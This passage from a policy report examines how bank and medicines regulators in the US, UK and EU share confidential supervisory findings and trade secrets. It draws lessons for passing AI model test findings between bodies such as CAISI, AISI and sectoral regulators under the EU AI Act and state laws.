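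Congress created the CFPB in 2010 without adding it to either provision, and banks worried that if they gave it privileged documents, they could lose the privilege. The CFPB issued a rule, *Confidential Treatment of Privileged Information* (2012), that submitting documents to it would not waive privilege. But a court might have doubted whether an agency could decide this for itself, and that December Congress added the CFPB to both provisions with *Public Law 112–215* (2012).

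CAISI is now in the position the CFPB was in then. If a lab gave the OCC a lawyer's memo while answering questions about a bank's chatbot, section 1828(x) would protect the memo's privilege, because it covers "any person" who submits information to a bank supervisor. Neither section 1828(x) nor section 1821(t) would protect the privilege if the lab gave the same memo to CAISI. Section 1821(t) would cover a transfer from the OCC to CAISI, but not one from CAISI to the OCC. This hardly matters for a finding that contains only test results, which are seldom privileged. It matters more if testers want to read a lab's internal legal or incident reviews.

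### What is changing in 2026

Congress does not appear to have changed these privilege rules recently. The list of amendments in the U.S. Code's *Regulations governing insured depository institutions* ended in 2018 when last checked in April 2026. The FDIC and the OCC have proposed new disclosure rules of their own, in June and August respectively, but the Fed has kept the framework it adopted in 2020.

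A national bank currently needs the OCC's prior approval to disclose the OCC's confidential information, with some exceptions, according to the OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026). The FDIC's current rule is similar, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). The OCC and FDIC have both proposed letting banks share more without prior approval. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) describes the conditions, one of which could affect labs directly.

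Under the OCC's proposal, a bank could show CSI to a supplier without approval only if the supplier accepted the OCC's powers of examination and enforcement. The supplier would also have to be an American company with a contract and a genuine need for the information. The chatbot's developer, for example, would have to let the OCC regulate its service as though the bank performed it before the bank could show it the examiner's letter this way. Some suppliers would rather go without the findings than agree to that. Simpson Thacher expects the condition to be controversial and to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors.

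The bank might avoid this problem by describing the fault from its own records, which the proposal would exempt. But the exemption would not cover records the bank prepared for the OCC in response to an examination. If the bank tested the chatbot only because an examiner told it to, the results might be CSI. Simpson Thacher doubts that the proposal makes this boundary much clearer in difficult cases.

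The OCC would also require 15 days' notice before a bank shared CSI with the Fed or the FDIC, and 30 days' notice before it shared CSI with other agencies. That delay may be tolerable for a dispute about a bank's capital, but it is far too long for a fault that anyone could exploit by uploading a document, so an AI procedure would need an emergency exception.

A more promising part of the FDIC's proposal would let senior staff disclose information outside the listed categories for "good cause", after considering factors such as the recipient's intended use, whether another source exists and whether the document contains trade secrets. Officials could then help an agency that nobody thought to put on the list. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* notes that material differences between the Fed, OCC and FDIC rules would remain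 even if both proposals took effect.

### British gateways and European colleges

In Britain, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids the financial regulators, and anyone who gets confidential information from them, from disclosing that information without the consent of both the person who supplied it and the person it concerns. Section 349 allows the Treasury to make regulations creating exceptions, called information gateways, for particular bodies and functions. Under section 352, an official who discloses information unlawfully can go to prison for up to two years, but has a defence if they took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect the information was confidential.

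This ban also applies to the Fed's letter once the PRA receives it for its supervisory work. The PRA could send the letter to the FCA through a gateway, subject to whatever it promised the Fed.

The American rules are less severe on this point. *18 USC 1906* makes it a federal crime for examiners to reveal borrowers' names or loan collateral, and the Trade Secrets Act covers business secrets, but the OCC now proposes to drop its regulation's references to criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure. The threat of prison may reassure companies that supply secrets, but it can also make officials too cautious, since they risk prosecution for wrongly sharing a document and usually risk nothing for wrongly withholding it.

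Section 348 could be useful for AI findings because it protects information about the affairs of "any person", not just banks. If AISI gave the Bank of England a finding for use in supervision, the section's ban on disclosure would generally cover it, even though no financial regulator supervises the lab. The ban would also block most freedom-of-information requests to the Bank for the finding. However, the section does not give AISI permission to send the finding to the Bank.

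European Union law, mainly the Capital Requirements Directive, binds everyone who works for a bank supervisor to professional secrecy. Supervisors may publish confidential information only in summaries that do not identify individual banks, apart from cases under criminal law and some other exceptions. They may exchange it with each other, but they may pass a finding from another member state to a supervisor outside the EU only with the consent of the authority that supplied it, and only for the purposes to which that authority agreed. The directive also limits how supervisors may use the information they receive, but the permitted uses include imposing penalties, so the limit does not protect a bank from being fined on the basis of that information.

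When a bank operates in several countries, the lead supervisor, which is responsible for the whole banking group, sets up a supervisory college, a standing body of the authorities that oversee the bank's different parts. Members exchange findings, plan examinations and try to agree on how much capital the group needs. If they cannot agree within four months, the lead supervisor decides for the group and the local supervisors decide for their own subsidiaries, unless someone has asked the European Banking Authority to settle the matter. Supervisors from outside the EU may join if their secrecy rules are equivalent to the EU's.

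With separate gateways alone, the Fed must decide each time whether supervisors in London need to be told. A supervisory college solves this problem because its members already know each other and have a common plan, so a German official can ask whether branches overseen by other members use the same chatbot.

### Reaching the companies that supply banks

Banks rely on outside companies for much of their computing, and supervisors in all three jurisdictions can examine some of these suppliers directly. These examinations are the closest financial supervision comes to supervising an AI lab.

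| Law | How a supplier comes under it | Supervisors' powers | Labs and cloud hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Bank Service Company Act | By performing a covered service for a bank | Examine and regulate the service as if the bank performed it | No designation step; agencies do not publish a list of the suppliers they examine |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | EU financial authorities designate it as critical | Demand information, inspect and make recommendations; daily penalties for failing to cooperate | The first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic |
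| UK critical third parties regime | The Treasury designates it | Make rules, demand information and give directions | The Treasury had designated nobody by January 2026, a year after the rules took effect |

The American act dates from 1962 and lists services such as bookkeeping, statistical work and similar clerical functions. A chatbot that answers questions about account balances arguably qualifies. The case is weaker for a general-purpose model that a bank's software supplier uses, because the lab may be performing a service for the supplier rather than the bank.

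Even a regulator with clear legal power can get only limited access. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Fed examiners had visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia. An Amazon employee reportedly escorted them, and they could read certain documents on the company's laptops but could not take anything away. A lab might accept similar terms for sensitive findings, but an examiner who leaves without a copy will struggle to prove later what the document contained.

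The European list includes the cloud hosts of the leading labs, and Google and Microsoft also develop their own models. If a bank buys a model through a designated cloud service, the EU authority that oversees the service could ask how the host secures the model. Designation does not give the authority the job of testing the model, and it would probably have to rely on the host's or the lab's account of how the model behaves. If a bank buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, this supervision of suppliers does not cover the purchase, although the bank's own supervisor can still require it to manage the risk.

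In January 2026, Britain's House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the lack of designations and urged the government to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Until the Treasury designates a supplier, the regulators can question the banks that use it but cannot use the regime's direct powers over the supplier.

### Secrecy and Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The Fed's own review, published the next month, found that supervisors had been slow to recognise the bank's problems and had not made it fix the ones they identified. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Fed staff began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, in August 2022 to correct the bank's risk management, but had not issued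 it when the bank failed seven months later. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also concluded that regulators had found problems but failed to escalate them quickly enough.

The public learned of the 31 findings only because the Fed chose to release its letters to the bank after the failure. While the bank was open, no outsider could ask why so many findings remained unresolved. California's supervisor shared responsibility for the bank and admitted in its own review that it too had not done enough to make the bank correct the problems. Sharing a finding with a second authority evidently does not ensure that either will act.

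Still, secrecy was probably not the main cause of the failure. The bank's published accounts showed unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its total equity, yet most investors and depositors did not react until March. Publishing the supervisors' letters in 2022 might have brought better supervision, but it might also have started the run earlier. The stronger criticism of confidentiality is that it hid how slowly the supervisors acted, which no one could have learned from the bank's accounts.

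Old findings could become public on a timetable. Under the OCC's proposal, CSI could be released in response to FOIA requests after 25 years. Under a similar rule at the Fed, the 2022 letters to Silicon Valley Bank would have stayed confidential until 2047 if the Fed had not published them voluntarily. In a 2018 case about Germany's financial regulator, the EU's Court of Justice held that business secrets normally lose their protection after five years unless the company shows that they still matter. Five years of protection would be more than enough for most AI findings, since few customers will still be using today's models in 2031. Instructions for making a weapon would need a different rule, because they remain dangerous after the model is withdrawn.

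### When supervisors did not share

Bank supervisors have sometimes limited each other's access to information even when the law allowed them to share it. Before Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, while the FDIC insured its deposits and stood to pay if it failed. The FDIC asked for more access to the bank, but the Office resisted, arguing that the FDIC had not shown the need required by an agreement between the agencies. The FDIC therefore had to prove the bank was in danger before it could see the evidence. The two agencies' inspectors general reported in 2010 that the Office eventually granted more access but still limited the FDIC's review of the bank's home loans.

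A testing agreement could easily create the same problem. If CAISI may share a finding only when the OCC demonstrates a specific risk, the OCC will usually be unable to ask. A summary like the one the CFPB can give other agencies would help, as would a rule requiring the holder of a finding to explain any refusal to share it.

The CFPB has been cautious about sharing supervisory information with partner agencies, and it abandoned a proposal to change its standard for doing so (CFPB, 2020). Its rules still let it share this information only with agencies that have jurisdiction over the bank concerned, but it can share other confidential information with any federal or state agency if the information is relevant to that agency's legal powers.

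Leaks can interrupt sharing even when the law compels it. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that hackers had read the emails of about 100 of its officials for more than a year, including sensitive information about banks. Several large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, reportedly cut back what they sent to the OCC electronically. This could slow the examiners' work, although the banks could not end the examinations. In July 2026 the bank regulators promised to tell affected banks about any material breach involving confidential supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevented this (Federal Reserve Board, 2026). In the same statement, they insisted on access to sensitive information at all times during an examination. A lab would be freer than a bank to share less after such a breach, so a testing body should promise labs at least the same notice.

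### What an AI testing scheme could borrow

The biggest difference between bank supervision and a voluntary AI testing scheme is that banks cannot refuse examination. American supervisors may generally use shared findings in enforcement, and EU law expressly allows it, but banks still submit to examinations because they need their licences. If a voluntary AI scheme had the same sharing rules, some labs might decline the deeper tests. Banking therefore offers little evidence about whether labs would accept the use of findings in enforcement, and it cannot show that limits on that use are unnecessary.

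Bank supervision also differs from AI testing in jurisdiction. The Fed, the FDIC and New York's regulator all have duties concerning the same bank, so whether a recipient supervises the company in the finding is a reasonable test for sharing it. For an AI finding, that test would exclude almost every regulator. The OCC, for example, supervises the bank that uses the model, not the lab that trained it. A better test would be whether the recipient supervises firms that use the model or could be harmed by it.

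The onward-sharing rule should work well for AI testing. Notifying the supplier of a finding and letting it object takes little effort, and the rule would reassure a lab that the OCC could not quietly forward a transcript. A testing agreement can include this rule, along with the CFPB's existing requirement to return or destroy documents and its ban on personal copies. Ensuring that sharing does not waive privilege, however, requires a statute, because a contract between CAISI and a lab cannot bind a customer who later sues.

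A college could also be useful, perhaps organised around one widely used model. CAISI or AISI could bring together the regulators whose firms depend on the model, and each regulator could report problems as well as receive findings. But the lead supervisor in a banking college has legal power over the whole banking group, while a testing body could only lead the discussion. Each regulator would still decide what its own firms must do.

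Part of a gateway to U.S. bank supervisors may already exist. *12 USC 1831m1* requires the head of every federal agency to tell the appropriate bank regulator about information they believe raises significant concerns about a bank's safety or soundness, "unless otherwise prohibited by law". Intelligence information follows a separate route. The duty would apply to the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI. Evidence that a named bank's help desk was exposing customers' records to anyone who asked could well qualify, but a general result about a model's hacking ability might be too remote from any particular bank.

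This provision requires disclosures except where the law prohibits them, and the Trade Secrets Act forbids disclosures except where the law authorises them, so whether each applies seems to depend on the other. CAISI could argue that a duty to disclose is itself an authorisation, and that a promise in a testing agreement is not a prohibition "by law". A lab would argue that its trade secrets are exactly what the exception protects. The Commerce Department's lawyers could settle their position in a written opinion now, before CAISI finds a fault.

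## What medicines regulation shows about sharing trade secrets between authorities

The information that medicines regulators hold is more like an AI lab's most valuable secrets than a bank examiner's letter is. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must send the FDA its trial results, the drug's full composition, and a description of how and where it will make the drug. A patent usually discloses the active molecule, but the company can keep many manufacturing details secret, such as the temperature at which a coating must dry for the tablet to release its drug slowly. A competitor who learned these details could skip years of trial and error.

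A drug company gives the FDA its manufacturing secrets because it cannot legally sell a drug without approval, and the FDA will not approve a drug without knowing how it is made, including details such as the drying temperature. No American law requires an AI lab to seek approval before it releases a general-purpose model, so a lab can refuse to explain its methods and still sell the model.

### Whom the FDA may tell

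Section 331(j) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to reveal a trade-secret method or process that the FDA acquired through its main powers, such as reviewing applications and inspecting factories. It makes exceptions for disclosure to staff of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, and to courts hearing cases under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Violators can face up to a year in prison. Congress can still obtain FDA records if a committee or subcommittee chair requests them for committee business.

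The FDA distinguishes trade secrets from confidential commercial information. A trade secret has to be directly connected with making the product. Confidential commercial information is other valuable business data that a company keeps private, such as unpublished trial results. Under these definitions, a lab's method of training a model to refuse requests might be a trade secret, but a table of how often the model gave the wrong dose would be confidential commercial information at most. Most of what a medicines regulator needs to know about a model would therefore fall into the second category, which is easier to share.

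*Communications with State and local government officials* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015) covers sharing with federal agencies (21 CFR 20.85) and states (21 CFR 20.88). *Communications with foreign government officials* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015) covers sharing with foreign governments (21 CFR 20.89).

| Recipient | What it promises in writing | Confidential commercial information | Trade secrets |
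|---|---|---|---|
| Other federal agencies | Not to pass the record on without the FDA's written permission | Company consent generally unnecessary, but stricter limits protect device makers' data | Generally unavailable outside the FDA's own department |
| State governments | That it has authority to protect the information, and will not disclose it unless the company agrees in writing or the FDA confirms it is no longer confidential | Company consent unnecessary if the FDA decides that sharing would serve public health | Company's written consent needed, except for commissioned officials and visiting scientists |
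| Foreign governments | The same as states | The same as states | Company's written consent needed, except for visiting scientists and, since 2012, some information about inspections and dangerous drugs |

Companies cannot veto most sharing of confidential commercial information. An FDA official who wants to send unpublished safety data to Texas can ask the company for permission, but can also send the data without it after deciding that Texas needs them to protect public health. In making that decision, the official may consider that the state could act faster than the FDA.

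The FDA sometimes shares trade secrets with a state official by commissioning them, which gives them much the same access as a temporary federal employee. The official acknowledges in writing that an unauthorised disclosure may be a crime. The FDA manual *Confidentiality* advises staff who send such material to attach a letter warning against further disclosure and to mark the envelope "To Be Opened By Addressee Only." A visiting state or foreign scientist can also read trade secrets on the FDA's premises during a joint review, after signing a confidentiality commitment and declaring no disqualifying financial interest. A testing body could similarly invite one medicines reviewer to its office to read transcripts from tests run with a model's safeguards off.

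Congress created the other route for sharing with foreign governments in 2012. Under section 379 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the head of the FDA must personally certify that a foreign government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. That government must promise in writing to keep them confidential until the company consents or the US health secretary declares a relevant emergency. The FDA may then share inspection information that that government could have obtained itself, for civil regulatory purposes only. It may share other trade secrets for an investigation, or to prompt one, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug could well cause serious harm or death.

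The section also protects some drug information that the FDA receives from foreign authorities. For example, the FDA can refuse a freedom-of-information request for a foreign inspection report if it received the report voluntarily and in confidence under a written agreement. This special protection ends on the date set in the agreement, or after 36 months if the agreement sets no date. Protection for most model findings could have a similar time limit.

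None of these rules protects an American company from punishment by the FDA. The agency's regulations leave it free to base enforcement on any information it holds, even information supplied voluntarily. If CAISI promised a lab that a finding would not lead to a penalty, the promise would not necessarily bind the FDA, so the FDA would have to sign the limit on the finding's use itself.

### One inspection report crosses the Atlantic

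Suppose FDA inspectors visit a factory in New Jersey that makes tablets for America and Europe. They find that workers skipped several moisture checks, and their report also includes the drying temperature, which is a trade secret. Ireland's medicines authority wants the report because Irish pharmacies sell the tablets.

Until 2017, the FDA blacked out trade secrets before sending such reports to Europe, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. That August, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Commission's health department signed a new confidentiality commitment that allowed the FDA to send full reports. The FDA still needed a separate agreement with each EU country before sending it an unredacted report (Brennan, 2017, *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*). By July 2023, it had agreements with all the EU's human-medicines authorities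 (FDA, 2023, *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*).

The Irish authority can therefore ask for the whole report. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) sets out the terms of the mutual recognition agreement, under which the EU and the United States rely on each other's factory inspections. The FDA has 30 calendar days to send the report. The Irish authority must normally accept it, which means relying on its factual findings, including that workers skipped the moisture checks. It doesn't have to agree with the FDA about how serious this was.

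The Irish authority can reject the FDA's inspection report in specific circumstances, for example if the report is inconsistent or patients have received defective tablets, but it must explain why. It can also ask the FDA to inspect again and specify what to look for. The FDA has 15 days to confirm whether it will. If it declines, the Irish authority can send its own inspectors, and the FDA's inspectors have a right to join them.

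The two authorities may also respond differently to the same facts. The FDA might send a warning letter, which notifies the company of violations but is not itself an enforcement action. The Irish authority might issue a statement of non-compliance, after which nobody could market the factory's products in the EU.

If the EMA also receives the report, it may pass it to national authorities that have their own arrangements with the FDA. The EMA's commitment, which the FDA publishes, requires it to tell the FDA promptly when it passes on trade secrets and to label them for the recipient. If a journalist requests the report under EU law, the EMA promises to rely in good faith on the law's exceptions, though a court could disagree. If a court or parliamentary inquiry demands the report, the EMA will tell the FDA where possible and try to keep the contents from the public.

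The commitment creates no legal obligations. But if the EMA leaked information, the FDA might stop sharing it, and the EMA would have to arrange more inspections of its own. A similar promise would probably work between CAISI and AISI, which both benefit from exchanging results. It might work less well with a consumer authority that receives findings and has none to offer in return.

Thirty days is too long to wait when a medicine is contaminated, so the agreement also requires each side to run an alert system for defects, recalls and counterfeits. Authorities send these alerts without waiting for a request. Any system for sharing model findings also needs to separate urgent warnings from routine reports.

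### How far duplicate inspections fell

The agreement's inspection provisions took effect in November 2017. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reports that by December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading information from European authorities. European authorities had also carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 at theirs. The FDA reduced its routine inspections in the EU by 25% in 2019 because of the agreement, according to RAPS's *FDA reports on drug quality oversight trends*.

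For later years, the FDA has published counts for fiscal 2023 (FDA), fiscal 2024 (*Inspections of Establishments*) and fiscal 2025 (*Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*). The US federal fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Routine foreign inspections the FDA recognised, worldwide | Recognised inspections at sites in the EU | FDA's own routine inspections in the EU, drugs and devices |
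|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 199 | 170 | 266 |
| 2024 | 206 | 177 | 207 |
| 2025 | 392 | 368 | 199 |

The FDA's own routine inspections in the EU fell by a quarter over these two years, but the agreement may not explain much of the fall. Nearly all of it came in 2024, when the number of recognised EU inspections barely changed. In 2025 that number doubled, yet the FDA made only eight fewer inspections itself. The last column also includes medical device factories, which the agreement doesn't cover. Many of the extra European reports probably concerned factories that the FDA would not have visited that year, so they gave it new information but didn't save it an inspection. The 157 deferred inspections are better evidence that the agreement saved inspections.

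Companies report less duplication too. The European drug industry's federation, EFPIA, found in its *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026) that foreign inspections were decreasing. Nobody seems to have measured whether patients are safer as a result. Abdoo notes that a National Academies committee found surprisingly little data on the successes and problems of such agreements around the world. Whoever sets up an AI scheme should probably decide what to count before it starts, such as how many findings lead a regulator to act.

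The agreement has also grown slowly. FDA staff began observing European audits in 2014, and the agency recognised the last national authority for human medicines in July 2019. It recognised the authorities of Malta and Slovakia only for some products. The agreement was still not being applied to human vaccines in June 2026, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Work on including pre-approval inspections stopped in 2021 and has made little progress since, according to the industry article *Despite MRA*.

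### Publishing instead of sharing privately

The same agencies also publish some of what companies tell them. Under a policy adopted in 2014, the EMA publishes the clinical reports behind its decisions on new medicines, including medicines it turns down. Companies propose redactions and the EMA decides which to accept. The reports describe trials, so manufacturing details such as the drying temperature stay private. The EMA published the first reports in October 2016, and in the first year it redacted commercial information on only about 0.01% of 1.3 million pages. It suspended most publication at the end of 2018 as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam, and restarted in September 2023.

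The FDA long withheld most letters explaining why it had not approved a drug, unless it later approved the drug. In July 2025 it put more than 200 of these letters in a public database. All of them concerned products it had since approved, and most were already public, according to *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025). In September the FDA posted 89 more, for pending or withdrawn applications. Many of these were heavily redacted, according to BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters*. The FDA also promised to publish future letters soon after sending them.

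One reason to publish rejection letters is that companies' own accounts of them have been incomplete. In 2015, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 rejection letters with what the companies had announced. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and another 13 press releases mentioned none of the reasons in the letter. A regulator that plans to learn of CAISI's findings by asking the lab could get a similarly incomplete account.

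Companies have resisted the publication of drug rejection letters. An unnamed company petitioned the FDA, complaining that companies had too little say and that letters had gone out with confidential details unredacted, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). The FDA stopped publishing new letters in April 2026 and resumed on 10 July with 14 letters, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*. The law firm Debevoise warned in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) that investors could compare the letters with a company's statements and sue over discrepancies. Private sharing between the FDA and the EMA creates much less of this risk.

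There appears to be no public evidence that either policy deterred a company from seeking approval. The EMA recommended 93 medicines in 2015, 81 in 2016, 92 in 2017 and 84 in 2018, with no clear decline after publication began. These figures are weak evidence, because companies had applied for many of the medicines earlier and the totals also depend on many other factors. It's too soon to judge the effect of the FDA's letters. Some companies went to court to keep their reports confidential, and two lost in the EU's Court of Justice in 2020, but these lawsuits don't show that companies were deterred from seeking approval.

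The drug industry's behaviour shows that companies may object strongly to disclosure and still comply when the law gives them no other way to sell. But AI labs can decline tests, so we can't infer that they would tolerate publication.

### What would work for model findings

The standing commitments would be the easiest part for a testing body to copy. The EMA and the FDA agreed on how to handle trade secrets before they knew which factories would have problems. If CAISI and the FDA waited for a dangerous finding before negotiating, patients would be using the product while lawyers discussed the terms of onward sharing. A lab could consent to the commitment in its testing agreement, so it would know in advance who might see its results.

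A testing body should also prepare full and redacted versions of its findings when it writes up the test, while staff still remember which details matter. Most regulators would need only the fault, the model version, the safeguards in place and the failure rate, so the redacted version could give these and leave out the text of a working attack. But the FDA's earlier practice shows the drawback of redaction. According to Pink Sheet, the EMA said that full exchange had been impossible while the FDA removed trade secrets.

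Someone also has to receive the document. The FDA has a mailbox for questions about the agreement, and the EMA is the contact point for European inspectorates, according to EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*. Even a shared mailbox would be an improvement for AI findings if a named office had to answer it. Setting one up would be easy and would not require new legislation.

Agreed test methods would be much harder to copy. European and American inspectors apply essentially the same manufacturing standards, and the FDA still spent about five years checking how well each country applied them. AI testers have no comparable standards, so CAISI and AISI might use different prompts, tools and time limits and reach different scores for the same model. A medicines regulator could not rely on either score as it would on an inspection result. It could more safely rely on specific facts that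 its own staff could check, such as the exact question, the model version and the wrong answer.

The greatest difference is still the FDA's power to withhold approval. A standing commitment can reassure a lab that already wants to cooperate, but it gives a reluctant lab little reason to do so. However, the FDA may have some indirect influence over a lab when a company builds a medical device on the lab's model.

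### When a medical device runs on a general-purpose model

Suppose a company sells dosing software for nurses, and CAISI discovers that the model it runs on doubles a child's dose of painkiller when the child's weight is given in pounds. To find other products built on the model, the FDA could start with its public list of AI-enabled devices. In 2025 it said it would explore ways to mark the devices on the list that use large general-purpose models. If the FDA's records don't identify the model and version, it will have to ask the manufacturers.

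If the software is awaiting clearance, the FDA's reviewer can ask the manufacturer to run CAISI's questions on the finished product, and can hold the application until the answers arrive. If the software is on sale, the FDA can inspect the manufacturer's complaint files and ask how it tested doses entered in pounds. American rules require device makers to evaluate their suppliers, so an inspector can also ask how the company checked the model before choosing it. If the product makes the same mistake, the manufacturer will normally recall or correct it, and the FDA can order a recall if the danger is serious enough.

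The FDA may struggle to tell the manufacturer why it is asking. The manufacturer is not a government agency, so 20.85, 20.88 and 20.89 don't cover disclosure to it, and the lab may regard the finding as confidential. The FDA could ask every maker of dosing software how its product handles pounds, without naming the model. That would be sensible for a minor fault but too slow for one that doubles a dose. The testing agreement should therefore allow a regulator to warn affected manufacturers in an emergency, even if they are the lab's customers and might cancel their contracts.

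Repairing the model could cause a further problem. A device maker may need new clearance if an update significantly affects safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already approved a plan for such changes. A lab that corrects the dosing error for all its customers without telling them might therefore put the device maker in breach of its clearance. If the device still uses an older version of the model, the repair may not reach it at all.

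The FDA already accepts confidential information from suppliers through device master files. A supplier, such as a company that makes a special plastic for implants, sends its secret formula directly to the FDA. With the supplier's permission, a device maker can then refer to the file in its own application without seeing it. An AI lab could similarly submit CAISI's findings and an account of its safeguards, and update the file when the model changes.

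Master files would give the FDA some of the leverage that a testing body lacks. The FDA can't require a lab to submit a file, but it can decline to clear the dosing software if the application leaves important questions about the model unanswered. The manufacturer would then press the lab for answers or choose another model. How well this works depends on how much the lab earns from medical customers. A lab with hundreds of millions of ordinary users might decide not to submit a file for the sake of a few device makers.

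In Britain, the MHRA would use the finding somewhat differently, because it doesn't assess most devices itself before they go on sale. Private organisations called approved bodies assess many of the riskier ones. If the dosing software were awaiting assessment, the MHRA would need permission to give the finding to the approved body, and a rule that allowed onward sharing only with public authorities would not provide it. For devices already on sale, the MHRA can demand information from the manufacturer and restrict or stop supply.

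The FDA could send the MHRA confidential commercial information about the fault without the lab's consent, if it decided that this would serve public health and the MHRA had given the usual written assurances. But the exception for sharing trade secrets about dangerous products covers only drugs, so the FDA would need the lab's consent to send a trade secret such as a description of how training caused the dosing error. The two countries' mutual recognition agreement is also limited to medicines.

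When the product is not a medical device, the FTC may be better placed to act. The two agencies already have a procedure for misleading food advertisements. Before taking certain actions, the FDA must send the FTC its reasons and supporting records. If the FTC replies within 30 days that it is handling the matter, the FDA must wait, but it can proceed if the FTC has not brought a case within 60 days after the FDA receives the reply. Neither time limit applies when there is an imminent hazard to health. Congress has not extended this procedure to chatbots, but the agencies could agree on similar deadlines for model findings so that neither assumes the other is dealing with the doubled dose.

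## Powers already in law in the European Union, California and New York

Banks and drug companies give regulators confidential information largely because the law requires it, and three laws now place some similar requirements on AI labs. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents about a general-purpose model and test the model. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both state laws require labs to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents to a state office.

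| Question | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which test findings must a lab hand over? | On request, its test documents and access to the model | Published summaries at release; confidential summaries about internal use | The same |
| Which incidents must it report? | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
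| To whom? | The AI Office; also national authorities "as appropriate" for incidents | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast? | By the date in each request; incidents "without undue delay" | Internal-use summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | Internal-use summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours |
| Who else may see it? | National authorities, under conditions | For incident reports: the governor, legislature, federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities |
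| For what purpose? | Enforcing the Act and investigating systemic risks | Overseeing catastrophic risks | Overseeing catastrophic risks |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In both states, a lab that discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable police or public safety agency within 24 hours.

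### What the AI Office can demand

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the full text with the changes marked. Only the European Commission may enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Article 55 places the strictest duties on developers of models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

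Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a lab to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. That includes the lab's own test results, and probably also any report that an outside tester such as AISI gave the lab, even if the two had agreed to keep it confidential.

Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate the model if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member state representatives. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an evaluation by alerting the AI Office to a model.

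Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask a lab for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. It can also ask for every level of access that the lab's own employees have, so a lab would struggle to withhold a version without safeguards that it keeps for its staff. The Commission can also make the lab switch off logging so that the lab cannot see which questions the evaluators asked.

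The Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This does not automatically exclude evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, but their work for labs could count against them.

A lab that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the substantive rules. The Commission can also tell a lab to restrict or withdraw a model. In an emergency, it can act before opening formal proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage to health. However, evaluations under the Act take place only when the AI Office decides to start one, not as a routine check before release.

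### Serious incidents

A lab whose model poses systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A lab would have to report a model's recommendation of a double dose if a child fell seriously ill as a result, but not if a tester noticed the error before anyone took the medicine. In the second case, the AI Office could still obtain the test result by requesting it under Article 91.

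The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets more exact deadlines. A lab that has signed it should report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and serious harm to health within 15.

Under Article 73, companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems will separately have to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or scores people for loans, and many medical devices. If an incident involves a breach of fundamental rights law, the national authority must tell the bodies that enforce that law. For medical devices, the Article 73 duty covers only such breaches, because existing device law already requires manufacturers to report injuries.

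### The confidentiality rule

Under Article 78, the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act must protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. The article does not let the lab veto sharing between authorities, and it does not affect the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings.

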